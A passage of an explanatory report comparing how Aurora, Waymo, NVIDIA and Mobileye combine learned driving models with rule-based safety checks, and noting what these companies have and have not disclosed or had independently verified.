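Aurora combines learned driving with rules it calls invariants, such as stopping at red lights (Urmson, 2024, *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*). Recordings of human drivers are a poor source for such rules, because people often roll through stop signs and the software would learn to do the same. But the traffic code does not specify how quickly to slow down after another driver cuts in, so Aurora's software learns that from expert drivers.

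The software proposes a range of possible movements many times a second, ranks them and starts to carry out the best. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains that Aurora builds simple requirements into the proposals, such as leaving out any path a truck could not physically drive. The ranking enforces more complex ones. For instance, the truck may not avoid one expected collision by causing another, a condition that also appears in the fifth rule of RSS. Other invariants cover rare events with few good examples to learn from, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down a motorway.

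Bagnell notes that many of these are invariants in the same sense as in the ground-robot proofs, which is a demanding standard. A truck travelling at 80 km/h that can brake at 3 m/s² needs 82 metres to stop, even if it brakes immediately. A rule that takes effect only at the red light applies too late, so the invariant has to be that the truck can still stop before the line. Aurora has published neither its invariants in this form nor a proof that they hold. Bagnell does not explain what the truck does if every proposal breaks a rule.

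Writing such rules requires software that represents the world in terms people can understand. Bagnell points out that nobody can write "don't depart the roadway" for a system that doesn't represent roadways. In *AI Transparency*, he argues that separate internal predictions also reduce the number of test cases needed. Suppose there are 100 ways a traffic light can look and 1,000 arrangements of traffic. Testing the two separately takes 1,100 cases, whereas testing every combination takes 100,000. Separate testing is enough only if the traffic does not affect how well the software recognises the light, which it might if a lorry blocks the view.

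Aurora also reports that it simulated fatal tractor-trailer collisions that occurred on the route between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022, and that its software would have prevented all of them. Aurora ran this test itself, and the result is for the whole driving system, so it does not show what the invariants contributed.

### Waymo's onboard check

Waymo's cars use a large learned model to generate their paths. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model also produces an explicit description of objects, their properties and the road layout, which lets a separate onboard layer check each path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says this layer compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

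Waymo says this layer, which sounds like a shield, is itself AI-based and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. The limits may be fixed while a learned component judges whether a path respects them. A proof about the limits would then not be enough, because the component could misjudge a path.

Waymo calls the layer independent, but the model that generates the paths also supplies signals for validating them. Waymo does not say what other information the layer uses. If the layer relied on the model's list of objects, it would approve a path through a pedestrian missing from that list.

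### Relying on learning

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing end-to-end systems, which they say can reason in a humanlike way. Their vehicles may still have a separate check, since NVIDIA also uses an end-to-end model and puts guardrails behind it.

The main argument for learning is that rules handle negotiation badly. Urmson, who favours fixed rules for some purposes, describes a driver nearing a motorway exit who wants to move into a small gap in the next lane. The car behind the gap slows slightly, which might be an invitation or a coincidence. No simple set of rules gives the right answer. NVIDIA's safety report adds that a single model avoids overcomplicated chains of software, in which engineers decide in advance what each part may pass to the next.

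These are good reasons to let a model choose among safe actions, but not to let it choose unsafe ones. A stronger objection to an envelope is that it also forbids some actions that would have turned out well, as RSS does when a car needs to push into slow traffic. A developer who expects the model to become very reliable may decide that the lost freedom outweighs the benefit of the check. Without the envelope, all the evidence of safety must come from testing the model, which requires the enormous mileages that Topan and colleagues describe.

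Waymo and Aurora both say they tried end-to-end systems. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. Aurora's Urmson predicts that developers who start with a pure system will end up patching it with rule after rule. Both companies know the technology well, but neither has published the results of its trials. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo recommends favour Waymo, which has a long head start.

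### Published assumptions and overrides

The companies disclose much more about the structure of their checks than about the limits inside them.

| Check | Fixed assumptions about people | What the company has published | Response to an unsafe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye, RSS | Braking, acceleration, response time, speed of hidden road users | Formulas, but not the values in its cars | Brakes or hands over to the fallback system |
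| NVIDIA, Safety Force Field | Safety procedure, hardest braking, pedestrians' top speed | Method, with most values left open | Makes the smallest safe correction |
| NVIDIA, Halos guardrails | Not stated | Diagram and general description | Uses the modular stack's plan |
| Aurora, invariants | Not stated; the examples limit the truck's own behaviour | Examples of rules | Chooses another proposal |
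| Waymo, validation layer | Not stated | General description | Blocks the path; the replacement is not stated |

None of these accounts includes how often the check overrides the planner, and readers cannot work this out from crash statistics. Suppose two fleets each have one serious crash per million hours. In the first, the learned planner makes a dangerous proposal once every 1,000 hours, and the check stops all but one in 1,000 of these proposals. In the second, the planner makes a dangerous proposal once every million hours, and the check stops none of them. If the check were disabled, the first fleet would have 1,000 times as many serious crashes, while the second fleet's crash rate would not change.

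An override rate would still be hard to interpret without the limits, because a low rate could mean that the planner is good or that the check permits almost anything. Companies would need to publish both the rate and the limits, along with how often the check intervened when there was no danger.

### What outsiders have verified

Independent assessors have examined parts of NVIDIA's system. The inspection company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's operating system and development processes to ISO 26262, the standard for hardware and software faults. TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems, and also assessed NVIDIA's safety planning for a driverless system. The planning assessment shows that the planned work is suitable, but not that the finished car is safe. NVIDIA does not mention any check of the Safety Force Field proof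 in its accounts of these assessments.

NVIDIA also runs its own laboratory, accredited by an outside body, to inspect how other companies build NVIDIA products into their vehicles.

Strauss and Mitsch checked RSS's single-lane distances by machine, using their own model and controller. Independent researchers have confirmed that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but this is evidence about the whole vehicle and its operation, not the validation layer alone.

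The company accounts give good reason to think the architecture is practical. Waymo says it checks every path its cars propose, and those cars complete journeys in ordinary traffic, so such a check can run fast enough without making the service unusable. NVIDIA and Mercedes have put a learned driver and a conventional one into the same production car.

But they cannot show that a published proof covers the software in any vehicle on the road. To show this for RSS, Mobileye would have to disclose the limits its cars use and let an assessor confirm that the code applies the proved formula to all nearby road users. The assessor would also need evidence that perception errors and braking performance stay within the margins the code allows. Bohrer and colleagues linked a proof to the machine code of a slow robot driving in a straight line, but no manufacturer has published the equivalent for a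 car.
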